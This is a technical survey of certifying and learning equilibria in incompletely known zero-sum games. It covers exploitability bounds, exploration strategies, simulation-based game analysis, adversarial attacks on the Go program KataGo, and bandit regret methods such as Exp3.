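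The correctness theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − 2/*t*² that the widened bounds contain the bounds the learner would have computed from the exact chance probabilities. This holds for every pair of strategies at once, however the learner explores. After 1,000 playthroughs, the chance of error is at most two in a million. The learner can then solve the lower-bound and upper-bound versions of the tree as before, and *U* − *L* again bounds the gap.

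Statisticians usually define a confidence sequence as a series of intervals that is valid at all times at once, as *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) does. This is slightly stronger than Zhang and Sandholm's theorem, which covers one value of *t* at a time. The difference matters if a learner checks its gap after every playthrough and stops once the gap is small enough. But the error probabilities from the 1,000th playthrough onwards add up to only about 0.002, so the chance that any of those bounds is wrong is no higher than that.

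Prior knowledge about chance helps a lot. If the learner knows that two chance events have the same probabilities, like two rolls of one die, it can pool their counts. If it knows the probabilities exactly, it needs no radius.

### Why optimistic exploration closes the gap

To find out how quickly the gap shrinks, Zhang and Sandholm add up the learner's uncertainty over all its playthroughs. The uncertainty in one playthrough is the difference between what the chosen pair of strategies earns in the upper-bound version and what it earns in the lower-bound version. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected total after *T* playthroughs is at most

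2 · C_T · √(2*TM*) + N_T

where N_T is the number of positions in the explored tree and *M* is the largest value of |A_h| log 2 + log(2*T*² · C_T · *n*) at any chance event.

Each position adds at most 1 to the total uncertainty when it first enters the tree, which accounts for the N_T term. After that, only chance events add uncertainty. The *k*th visit to one adds an amount proportional to 1/√*k*, so *K* visits add about 2√*K* times a constant. Repeatedly playing into uncertain parts of the tree therefore makes them less uncertain. Zhang and Sandholm found this the most surprising result in the paper. It holds for any exploration rule, and no term in it depends on the unexplored part of the game.

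A foolish rule can still leave the gap wide, since it may remove uncertainty only about strategies that nobody should use. Optimistic exploration prevents this. Each side plays the strategy from its own optimistic model, and by the inequalities behind the earlier stopping rule, the uncertainty of such a pair is at least *U* − *L*. The gap at each playthrough is therefore no larger than a quantity whose total is already bounded. Dividing that total by *T* shows that the smallest gap found in *T* playthroughs is, in expectation, at most

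2 · C_T · √(2*M*/*T*) + N_T/*T*

Because *M* grows like log *T*, the gap shrinks at a rate of about √(log *T* / *T*), so halving it takes slightly more than four times as many playthroughs.

This formula describes the rate well but is usually too loose to be useful as a guarantee. With 100,000 playthroughs, its first term is about 0.045 for one two-outcome chance event and almost 5 for 100 such events, although no gap in this game can exceed 1. The learner instead reports the *U* − *L* computed from its own tree, which Zhang and Sandholm found to be much smaller in practice. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares methods by the number of playthroughs they need in the worst case. This method does poorly by that measure because it has to estimate a full model of the game.

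### Two slot machines and the limit on any method

No method that gives the same guarantee can have a faster rate for every game. Zhang and Sandholm prove this using a one-player game with two slot machines. The right machine always pays 1/2. The left machine pays 1 with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and otherwise pays 0. After *t* pulls of the left machine, the learner has to decide which machine to favour.

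If ε is about √(log *t* / *t*), the left machine's record will make the worse machine look better with a probability of about one over a power of *t*. The learner then favours the worse machine, and its equilibrium gap is of order ε. A bound that must fail less often than this has to allow for a gap of that size. For example, a machine that pays 48.1% of the time will appear to pay more than half the time in about one in 10,000 runs of 10,000 pulls. A learner that must be wrong less often than that cannot rule out a shortfall of between 0.01 and 0.02.

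The log *t* in this limit comes from requiring the probability of error to keep falling. If a fixed overall probability of error is acceptable, the bounds can be slightly tighter, with a width that shrinks as fast as √(log log *t* / *t*) but no faster, according to *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021).

The limit also describes the hardest game for each *t*, since ε gets smaller as *t* grows. Any particular game may be easier. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee*, give a method for matrix games with noisy payoffs. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as 1/ε, where ε is now the permitted bias in the estimated equilibrium, compared with 1/ε² at a rate of 1/√*T*. Their bound also depends on constants of the particular matrix and can be very large. A limit on bias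 is also a weaker guarantee than a bound that almost never fails. Less is known about games with several moves. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) shows that an existing algorithm learns faster in easy matrix games, but leaves the extension to game trees as an open problem.

### Replacing the exact solver

Solving two versions of the tree after every playthrough is slow and may be impossible for a big tree. Zhang and Sandholm's faster variant gives each player a regret minimiser, a procedure that adjusts a strategy after every round so that its average regret tends to zero. One example is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method in poker programs. CFR keeps a running total of regret for every action at every information set.

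In each round, the two regret minimisers output their current strategies. Each then receives feedback calculated from its own player's optimistic model, against the opponent's current strategy. One playthrough with these strategies extends the tree and updates the counts. CFR works easily with a growing tree, because a new information set starts with zero regret and changes nothing elsewhere.

Each player's final strategy is its average over all the rounds. To bound the gap, the learner computes the most anyone could earn against the opponent's average strategy in the upper-bound version and subtracts the least its own average strategy could earn in the lower-bound version. This takes only a few passes over the explored tree. The variant also works outside two-player zero-sum games, where it approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared random plan that no player would gain by abandoning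 before play begins.

The disadvantage is that the provable gap can rise as well as fall. Suppose the learner has reached a two-outcome chance event 20 times in a game with two players and no other chance events. If it never returns to the event, the event's radius grows from 0.63 after 1,000 playthroughs to 0.86 after a million. The upper bound on a neglected strategy therefore rises, and a lucky outcome on the next visit can raise it further. The provable gap depends on the best alternative that the bounds allow, so it can rise too. This is hard to avoid, because a bound that never rose would keep the same probability of being wrong forever.

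Zhang and Sandholm recover the rate in theory by using the bounds as they stood at each playthrough, instead of applying the latest bounds to the whole history. The resulting quantity is awkward to compute. A sampled estimate is easier, but it is uninformative until the number of playthroughs is around the square of the number of positions in the tree, or about three billion playthroughs for a tree of 54,421 positions. They used the fluctuating bound in their experiments, and whether that bound is small most of the time is an open question.

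They also warn against feeding CFR noisy payoffs without the added radius, which a programmer might do because some versions of CFR save time by learning from sampled payoffs. If one of two slot machines is worse, a learner trained this way will eventually, and correctly, stop playing it for good. But the radius for the abandoned machine keeps growing with log *t*, until that machine's upper bound exceeds the better machine's. From then on the provable gap never closes, even though the learner's strategy is right. Including the radius in the feedback fixes this, because the rising upper bound makes the learner return to the neglected machine. If the chance probabilities are known, there is no radius and the problem does not arise.

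Optimism can also waste playthroughs when both players are optimistic. Loftin, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which one player chooses among several difficult tasks. In all but one of them, the opponent can immediately end the game in a tie, so learning those tasks is pointless. But if both players are optimistic about an unfinished task, the opponent lets it go ahead, and the learner practises a task that no sensible opponent would allow. Loftin and colleagues avoid this by having each player explore against the strongest opposing strategy found so far.

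Zhang and Sandholm's exact method largely avoids this problem because it takes the learner's strategy from a version of the game in which the opponent works against the learner under the same payoffs. Their regret-minimising variant seems more vulnerable to it, because each side trains against the other's optimistic strategy.

### Provable and true gaps in Goofspiel and Leduc

Zhang and Sandholm ran their experiments on 4-rank Goofspiel with the prizes in random order (54,421 positions) and 13-rank Leduc poker with limited raises (166,366 positions). Both games are small enough that they could compute the true gap and compare it with the provable one. Payoffs run from −10 to 10 in Goofspiel and from −13 to 13 in Leduc, so before any exploration the learner knows that the gap is at most 20 and 26, respectively.

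They ran the exact method, solving the tree again after every 100 playthroughs, and the regret-minimising variant with a sampled form of CFR. As a benchmark, they also ran sampled CFR on its own, which needs the fully expanded tree and provides no useful certificate. In a further run, they used the exact method without any assumptions about how the chance events were related, so the learner could no longer pool its counts.

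All the methods approached equilibrium at a long-run rate of about 1/√*t*. Each certificate method also proved a gap below the trivial 20 or 26 after fewer playthroughs than the game has positions. This shows that the bounds become informative early, but it is a weak test, since a provable gap of 19 in Goofspiel would pass.

The provable gap has to allow for sampling error even when the strategies are already good. After 54,421 playthroughs of Goofspiel, the radius formula requires the draw of the first prize alone to separate *U* from *L* by at least 0.6 points, even if the learner knows everything else about the game and plays perfectly. Yet both players have the same bids and the same information at that point, so the value is 0 whichever prize comes first, and the probabilities of the draw don't affect it. Zhang and Sandholm ask whether certificates could take advantage of chance events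 like this, whose outcomes are worth nearly the same under a given pair of strategies, but they do not have a method for it.

For two-player zero-sum games, they recommend the exact method if the simulator is slow compared with the solver, and the regret-minimising variant if the simulator is fast.

### Choosing informative playthroughs

If the learner can play only a limited number of times, finding a good strategy may be more urgent than proving that it is good. *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* (Martin and Sandholm, 2020) gives the learner a fixed number of playthroughs in which it controls both players. The learner is judged only on the exploitability of the strategy it recommends at the end, not on the rewards it collects during these playthroughs.

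Their learner keeps a probability distribution over possible games and updates it after each playthrough using Bayes' rule. For each strategy, it finds the worst-case reward separately in each possible game, because the opponent is assumed to know the true game. It then averages these rewards over the distribution and recommends the strategy with the highest average. The cautious strategy in a certificate is instead chosen for the worst payoffs that the bounds allow, however unlikely they are.

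Martin and Sandholm compared seven ways of choosing the next playthrough:

| Rule | What the learner plays for both sides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any pair of actions, with equal probability | Slow |
| Min-count | The pair it has tried least | About the same as random |
| Greedy | The strategies it would currently recommend | Good at first, then stuck |
| ε-greedy | Greedy, but random a tenth of the time | Better than random, and does not get stuck |
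| UCB1 | Optimistic strategies, using visit counts | Better than ε-greedy |
| Bayes-UCB | Optimistic strategies, using its beliefs | Among the two best |
| Thompson | The equilibrium of one game drawn from its beliefs | Among the two best |

The greedy rule gets stuck because it keeps refining its estimate of a false equilibrium and never tries the actions that would reveal the error. The Thompson rule explores more when the learner is uncertain, because the games it draws then differ more from one another. It also takes less computation than Bayes-UCB, since it solves only one sampled game each time.

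These tests favoured the Bayesian rules. The games were small, with ten actions for one player, two for the other, and at most ten states. Martin and Sandholm also generated them from the same distribution that the learner used as its initial beliefs. In a real war game, nobody can be sure that the initial beliefs are so well chosen, and the method produces no certificate that would hold if they were wrong.

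*Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) analyses a version of the Thompson rule for matrix games with noisy payoffs. The learner tries every cell once, then repeatedly draws a matrix from its beliefs and plays that matrix's equilibrium for both sides. If the true game has only one equilibrium, the expected total of the gaps over *T* playthroughs grows as √*T*, or as log *T* if that equilibrium uses only one action per player. This was harder to prove than the corresponding result for slot machines, where playing a bad machine at least provides information about it, because in a game the learner can play a mistaken equilibrium without visiting the cell it is mistaken about.

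Abe and colleagues also find the exact constant in front of √*T*. For the running 2×2 game, with noise of standard deviation 0.2 on each observed payoff, their formula gives a total gap of about 290 over 100,000 playthroughs, or 0.003 per playthrough. This total is an expectation over many runs, and calculating it requires the true equilibrium, so a learner could not use it as a certificate during a run. The result also depends on controlling both players. Abe and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling can lose a steady amount per round against an opponent whose play keeps the relevant payoffs hidden.

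### Larger games and learned models

Researchers have certified strategies in much larger games when the learner has more than playthroughs. *CAP-DO* (2026) covers zero-sum games with 9,880 actions per player, whose payoff matrices would have nearly 98 million cells. It uses the double-oracle method, which solves a small matrix of selected actions, searches the full game for each player's best reply, adds these replies to the matrix and repeats. It also uses a learned model to identify promising actions. With the larger of two search budgets, *CAP-DO* certified every test game at this size, using an average of 4.4 searches of the full action space. But each search must return a true best reply, which a learner limited to playthroughs cannot find in a game it has only partly seen.

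Double oracle can also take exponentially many rounds. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs games in which the number of states is proportional to *k*. Each game has an equilibrium that uses only two strategies per player, but the algorithm can take at least 2^(*k*−1) rounds if it is unlucky in how it breaks ties.

*When Are We Near Nash?* reduces the computation needed for certification by calculating a bound from the regret totals that a solver already keeps. The bound also holds for games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum. On variants of Leduc poker, a refined version of the bound was typically about 1.4 times the true gap, where that gap was large enough to compare. However, the computation for each check grows with the number of end positions in the whole game, and the solver needs the chance probabilities.

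Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program, shows that growing a game tree while solving it can work on a far larger scale. Like the regret-minimising variant, it alternates between improving its strategies and expanding the tree, but only one player explores at a time while the other keeps its current strategy. Zhang and Sandholm prove that this method of expansion finds an exact equilibrium given unlimited time. However, Obscuro is given the rules of chess and has only seconds or minutes to choose a move.

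If the learner has no simulator to search, it can build a model of the game. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) trains one for games with hidden information but no chance events. In games small enough to measure exploitability, searching with a sufficiently large model produced less exploitable strategies than a method trained at the same time without search. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) has a language model write the simulator as a program from a description of the rules and a few randomly played games. If the program is correct, the resulting player approaches optimal play as it is given more computing time.

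A certificate from such a model would hold in the real game only if the model's errors were bounded. Establishing such a bound takes many simulations even for a simple payoff matrix. Lanier and colleagues found that their simulation budgets were too small to guarantee that every estimated payoff was within a fixed error of its true value.

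## Guarantees that cover only the opponents that were tried

When a game is too large to certify, a developer can still test a strategy against a finite set of opponents. The results are useful, but they support a much weaker guarantee than a certificate does.

### What a test can prove

A test finds the worst opponent in the test set, not the worst of all possible opponents, so its estimate of what a strategy guarantees may be too high but never too low, apart from sampling error. In the running 2×2 game, a test against column 2 is enough to prove that always playing row 1 has an exploitability of at least 1.2, while a test against column 1 alone reveals no weakness. In general,

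exploitability ≥ (value of the game) − (lowest expected reward against any tested opponent)

One bad result therefore proves a weakness, however many good results there are. A certificate puts an upper limit on exploitability, which good results against even a thousand opponents cannot do.

The formula requires the value of the game, which a learner in an unknown game usually doesn't know. Symmetric games are an exception. If two players swap sides evenly, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the value must be 0.5, so a program that loses 97% of its games to some opponent has an exploitability of at least 0.47. In other games, a bad result shows only that the strategy cannot guarantee more than it earned.

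### Simulating every pairing

Empirical game-theoretic analysis, surveyed by Wellman and colleagues, makes this kind of testing systematic. The analyst chooses a finite set of complete strategies for each player, such as 20 battle plans, and simulates every pairing many times. The analyst then enters the average results in a payoff matrix and solves it like any other.

These averages contain sampling errors, and a solver tends to favour plans whose results were lucky. The analyst therefore needs an error bound that holds for every cell at once. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, derive one from Hoeffding's inequality. Let *c* be the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs, and *m* the number of simulations per pairing. The average for one pairing then misses its true mean by ε or more with probability at most

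2 · exp(−2*m*ε²/*c*²)

The union bound says that the chance of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. A zero-sum game with *N* pairings has *N* payoffs to estimate, so the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most *N* times the expression above. Setting this total equal to a permitted failure probability δ and solving for *m* gives

*m* = *c*² · ln(2*N*/δ) / (2ε²)

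Suppose each side has 20 plans, so there are *N* = 400 pairings, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The analyst wants every win rate accurate to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. Then *m* = ln(16,000)/0.005, which rounds up to 1,937 simulations per pairing, or 774,800 altogether. At one simulation per second, that takes about nine days.

| Plans per side | Permitted error | Simulations per pairing | Total simulations |
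|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 1,937 | 774,800 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 7,745 | 3,098,000 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 2,858 | 114,320,000 |

Longer lists require many more simulations in total because the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of plans. The number of simulations per pairing hardly changes, because *N* appears inside a logarithm.

Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022) show in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* that if every cell is within ε of the truth, the strategy that looks best guarantees at least the value of the listed game minus 2ε. Mixing only averages cells, so the estimated worst-case reward of every mixed strategy is also within ε of the truth. The strategy that looks best may therefore be overrated by up to ε, and the one that is really best may be underrated by up to ε. In the nine-day example, the guarantee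 falls short of the listed game's value by at most 0.1.

Areyan Viqueria and colleagues also prove that every equilibrium of the true listed game has a gap of at most 2ε in the estimated game, so a search for all strategy pairs with gaps that small will miss none of them. Every pair that the search finds has a true gap of at most 4ε. Finding every equilibrium matters most in games that are not zero-sum, where one equilibrium can have much higher payoffs than another.

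An analyst can use each draw of the weather for all 400 pairings, because the union bound holds even when the errors in different cells are related. The example then needs only 1,937 draws of the weather, but the same number of simulations as before. Cousins and colleagues point out that this helps when the random conditions come from expensive data, such as market research on what bidders are willing to pay.

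Hoeffding's inequality also assumes the noisiest results possible. If one plan beats another 99% of the time, the results vary little, and Bennett's inequality, which uses the variance, requires only 206 simulations for that pairing. The analyst rarely knows the variance beforehand, so Cousins and colleagues estimate it during sampling and stop simulating each pairing once its estimated payoff is accurate enough. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues instead drop a plan once the data show that it is too poor to appear in any equilibrium.

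### Actions that fall between the listed ones

Many real choices, such as the angle of a missile launch, are continuous, so any finite list of options leaves out almost all of them. *Learning Probably Approximately Correct Maximin Strategies in Simulation-Based Games* (Marchesi, Trovò and Gatti, 2019) gives the example of a ground unit that fires a heat-seeking missile at an aircraft, which can then release a flare to deflect it. Because the aircraft responds after seeing the launch, the ground unit gains nothing by randomising. It wants a maximin strategy, which here means the single action with the best worst-case result.

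For a finite list, their method concentrates on the pairings that could change the decision. At each step, it takes the action that currently looks best and its strongest rival, and simulates each against the reply that looks most damaging to it. It stops when the leader's lower confidence limit exceeds the rival's upper limit minus a tolerance ε. In random test games, the runs that finished took between about 170 and 5,700 simulations on average, compared with 10,700 to 49,200 for an earlier method. The method was less reliable than its 90% confidence setting suggests. In one family of games, it found the exact maximin pair in only 67% of runs, though some of the pairs it chose instead may have been nearly as good.

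Marchesi and colleagues' bound on the number of simulations depends on both the logarithm of the number of pairings and a measure of the game's difficulty, which adds up a term for every pairing. Long lists therefore take more simulations than they suggest when they say that the number grows only with the logarithm.

To cover unlisted actions, they assume that the payoff changes smoothly as either player's action changes. Let *d* be the greatest distance from any possible action to the nearest listed one. The maximin reward computed from the list then differs from the true one by at most

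*b* · √(ln(4*a*/δ)) · *d*

with probability at least 1 − δ/2, where *a* and *b* describe how steep the payoff function is likely to be. Suppose that actions are numbers between 0 and 1, *a* and *b* are both 1, and δ is 0.1. With 21 evenly spaced actions per player, *d* is 0.025 and the error is at most 0.048, with 95% probability.

The learner has to know *a* and *b* beforehand, and in some games the assumption doesn't hold at all. If a missile just clears a ridge at one angle and hits the ridge at a slightly lower one, the learner finds out nothing about the second angle by testing the first.

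### When the opponent leaves the list

Without smoothness, the guarantee covers only the listed strategies. Suppose an analyst lists both rows of the running game but only column 1, and knows both payoffs exactly. The listed game has a value of 2, and the best strategy in it is always to play row 1. If the opponent plays column 2, however, the learner gets −1. More simulations of the listed cells would not have helped, because their payoffs were already known exactly. Against an unlisted strategy, the learner is guaranteed only the lowest possible payoff in the game.

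An opponent who switches from one listed plan to another halfway through the game is following a plan that isn't on the list, so the matrix does not cover them. It does cover an opponent who picks a listed plan at random before the game, because the expected result is then an average of cells.

In games with many moves, the learner's own training can leave the same kind of gap. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (Anderson, Darken and Hespanha, 2025) studies games in which only one player can act in each state. Q-learning stores a Q-value for every action in every state, which estimates the total reward that will follow if both sides play well. After each move, the program updates the Q-value using the reward it received and the estimated value of the next state. If the game has no chance events and always ends, the Q-values become exact after finitely many updates, provided that the program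 keeps trying every action in every state, which it can't do in a large game.

If learning stops early in a game with an opponent, the Q-value can be far too high, because the opponent may steer the game into states that the learner never visited. In a single-player game, the Q-value still gives the correct reward for the final policy, even if a better policy exists.

Anderson and colleagues therefore train against a list of policies for each side. In each training game, the current policy plays against either a listed policy or itself. Training may stop only when the set of visited states has stopped growing and the Q-values have stopped changing. No listed opponent can then lead the game out of the visited states, and the values within those states are consistent with one another, so the learner's reward against every listed policy is at least the Q-value at the start of the game. If the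 game includes chance events, the learner has to tolerate small changes in the Q-values when it stops.

The method was tested on a scenario with about a billion states in the Atlatl combat simulator, using 16 ready-made policies for each side. When training left these policies out, the red side's policy earned less than its Q-value against some of them, while the blue side's happened to earn at least its Q-value against all 16. When training included them, it met the stopping condition after about 500,000 games, and neither side's policy earned less than its Q-value against any of the 16. At the reported 2.5 milliseconds per game, this training takes about 20 minutes.

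Anderson and colleagues say the explored part is a very small fraction of the state space, but they give no figure. Even if every training game had reached 20 new states, together they would have covered only 1% of the billion states.

The method does not guarantee protection against every opponent policy, and the learner might be safer with a different policy of its own. Any state the learner never visits keeps its initial Q-value of 0, however bad it really is, whereas a certificate would assign it the worst possible payoff. Random exploration during training adds to the visited states, but the learner must eventually stop exploring randomly, or it will end up visiting every reachable state.

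### Attackers that beat superhuman Go programs

The board game Go shows how much damage an opponent that was not tried can do. It is evidence about self-play without guarantees, in which a program becomes extremely strong by playing against itself but nobody has bounded its exploitability. Because Go's rules are fully known, the case is not evidence about learning a game with missing rules.

KataGo is a superhuman Go program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its search is usually measured in visits per move, roughly the number of positions it examines. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies during its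 own search, but it could not see the network's weights. Training began against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

Wang and colleagues' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

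A second round of training produced a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

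When the players take each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was therefore at least about 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, so ranking programs by general strength would never have revealed the problem. Although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses. One of the researchers, a Go expert, later learned the cyclic attack from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

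### Each defence and the next attacker

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One of the others alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

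The table shows attackers' win rates, with KataGo's visits per move in brackets.

| Defence | Attack known beforehand | Newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| No early passing | 0% (no search) | 95.7% (4,096) |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2023 network | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

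Every defence coped well with the attack known beforehand but lost a large share of games to a new attacker. Most of the new attackers still used a ring of stones, but varied its size or contents in ways a human would find easy to handle. An exception was a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits. The developers added the new positions to KataGo's training, but another cyclic attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

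The nine-round defence comes closest to protecting against a growing list of attackers. The final version of KataGo beat all eight attackers from earlier rounds, then lost 42% of its games to the ninth. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker against this version, which won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. A developer who tested only against that attacker might have concluded that a moderate amount of search made KataGo safe, although the ninth attacker still won often when KataGo used 16 times that much.

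The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks cause the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that its own style of play avoids. Anderson and colleagues identified the same gap in Q-learning, where an opponent leads the game into states not seen in training.

The defences still made KataGo harder to beat. New attackers generally needed more computing power and won less often at high visit counts than the original attacker. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender, so Tseng and colleagues think a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not show how well later versions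 of KataGo would resist attack.

*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers greatly reduced the original cyclic attack's success rate from an average of 70.44%. But this test used a known attack, and the other defences passed it too.

It would also help to find weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations where a given program plays badly. It doesn't require training an attacker. A blunder in such a situation makes the program more exploitable only if an opponent can bring the situation about from the start of the game.

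All the Go attackers trained against a frozen program, which is realistic when anyone can download a copy and practise against it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender could instead keep updating its play while an attacker is learning to beat it.

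## Staying near the game's value while the payoffs are being learned

A program that keeps updating its play while an opponent tries to beat it loses payoff through its mistakes as it learns. The simplest version of this problem is a single matrix game repeated many times, without the changing situations of a war game. The learner chooses rows without knowing the payoffs, against an opponent who may know everything except the learner's next random draw. The learner's Nash regret, its total shortfall from the game's value across all rounds, measures how much it loses by not knowing the payoffs.

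### Knowing nothing but one's own actions

In 1968 Alfredo Baños proved that this loss vanishes on average in the long run. He found a class of rules that give the learner a long-run average reward of at least the value of the game, with probability 1, whatever the opponent does. The learner knows only its own list of actions, and after each round it sees its reward but not what the opponent did. The rewards may be random, as long as there is a limit on how widely they vary.

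These rules divide play into blocks of increasing length, and the learner keeps one mixed strategy throughout each block. With two actions, good block lengths are 1, 4, 9, 16 rounds and so on. After 10,000 rounds the learner is in its 31st block, so it has changed its strategy at most 30 times. *On Repeated Games with Incomplete Information Played by Non-Bayesian Players* (Megiddo, 1980) also proved that a learner can reach the value in the long run without prior beliefs about which game it is playing.

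The usual way to get a bound for a fixed number of rounds is to treat each row as a slot machine whose payout the opponent can change every round. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, give an algorithm for such machines called Exp3. With *n* rows and rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Give every row a weight of 1.
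2. In each round, play a row with probability (1 − γ) × (its share of the total weight) + γ/*n*, where γ is a small number.
3. Estimate the played row's reward as the reward received divided by the probability of playing that row. Estimate every other row's reward as 0.
4. Multiply each row's weight by exp(γ × estimated reward / *n*), and return to step 2.

The division in step 3 is importance weighting. Suppose that in the running 2×2 game the opponent plays column 1 and the learner plays row 1 with probability 0.4. Row 1 earns 2, which becomes 1 on the rescaled range. If the learner plays row 1, it estimates that row's reward as 1/0.4 = 2.5. Otherwise its estimate is 0. The average estimate is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, which matches the rescaled reward. The same holds for row 2, so both estimates are right on average even though the learner sees only the reward for the row it played and never sees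 the column.

The γ/*n* term keeps the learner trying every row. Without it, the learner might stop playing a row after a few bad rewards and never get the rewards that would show the opponent's play had made that row the better one. For two rows and 10,000 rounds, the recommended γ is about 0.009, so the learner picks a row uniformly at random in just under 1% of rounds.

### From low regret to the value

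Auer and colleagues prove that Exp3's expected regret over *T* rounds is at most

2.63 × (payoff range) × √(*Tn* ln *n*)

Regret compares the learner with the best single row in hindsight. Three steps turn this into a guarantee about the value *v*:

1. The equilibrium mix earns at least *v* on average in every round, whatever column the opponent plays, so over *T* rounds it would have earned at least *vT*.
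2. That total is a weighted average of what the individual rows would have earned. At least one row would therefore have earned *vT* or more.
3. If the learner's regret is at most *R*, its expected total is at least *vT* − *R*, and its average reward is at least *v* − *R*/*T*.

The learner does not need to know the value, the equilibrium or the number of columns. In the running game, whose value is 0.2, playing one of the two rows in every round would have earned at least 2,000 points over 10,000 rounds. The payoff range is 3, so the bound on regret is 929 points. The learner's expected total is therefore at least 1,071, or about 0.107 a round.

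| Rounds | Largest expected shortfall | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 929 | 0.093 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,290 | 0.0093 |

In any round of this game, the learner's expected reward is at most 1.2 below the value, so the guarantee for 100 rounds is barely better than no guarantee.

To set γ this way, the learner must know the number of rounds beforehand. Auer and colleagues also give a version that avoids this by restarting with new settings during play, but its bound on the shortfall is about four times as large. After 10,000 rounds of the running game, that bound allows a shortfall of 0.38 a round, so the learner might average −0.18.

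These bounds also apply only to the expected total, and a single run can go much worse. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that the variance of Exp3's results can be of order *T*², so its losses in an unlucky run can be proportional to the number of rounds. Auer and colleagues give a more complicated variant whose regret stays near √*T* with high probability, and that kind of bound is more useful to anyone who gets only one run.

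### Being optimistic about every cell

Exp3 ignores the opponent's actions even when it could see them. If the learner can see them, it can keep a separate average for each cell of the matrix. O'Donoghue and colleagues use these averages in an optimistic method for a matrix with *n* rows and *m* columns and payoffs between 0 and 1. Before each round, the learner calculates an upper estimate for every cell:

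upper estimate = (average reward in the cell) + √(2 ln(2*T*²*nm*) / (number of visits))

The algorithm uses an average of 0 and a count of 1 for a cell with no visits. It then plays the equilibrium strategy of the matrix of upper estimates.

The proof takes only a few lines. If every upper estimate is at least as high as the true payoff, the optimistic matrix has at least as high a value as the real one. The learner's mix earns at least this higher value in the optimistic matrix, whatever column the opponent plays. Its expected shortfall in a real round is therefore at most the average overestimate of the cells where play may land. But each visit to a cell also reduces its overestimate, and *K* visits to one cell cost about √*K* in total. Spread over all *nm* cells, this gives

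Nash regret ≤ 1 + 2√(*nmT* · ln(2*nmT*²))

which is of order √(*nmT*) apart from the logarithm. Cells that the opponent never plays cost nothing, however wrong the learner is about them.

For 10,000 rounds of the running game, this bound is about 5,400 points, almost six times Exp3's, partly because it allows for noise as large as the whole payoff range. The optimistic method did better in experiments than the comparison of bounds suggests. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested it on random games with ten actions for the learner and five for the other side. The other side was either "nature", which changed its mix at random every 50 rounds, or a hostile opponent who always played the best reply to the learner's current mix. They also tested K-learning, another optimistic method, which starts from prior beliefs about the payoffs.

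| Method | Average reward against nature | Rounds with a negative reward | Average reward against a hostile opponent | Rounds with a negative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 1.092 | 9.0% | 0.180 | 19.5% |
| Optimistic matrix | 0.995 | 3.4% | 0.299 | 18.8% |
| K-learning | 0.935 | 0.7% | 0.421 | 5.1% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.787 | 2.3% | 0.027 | 37.4% |

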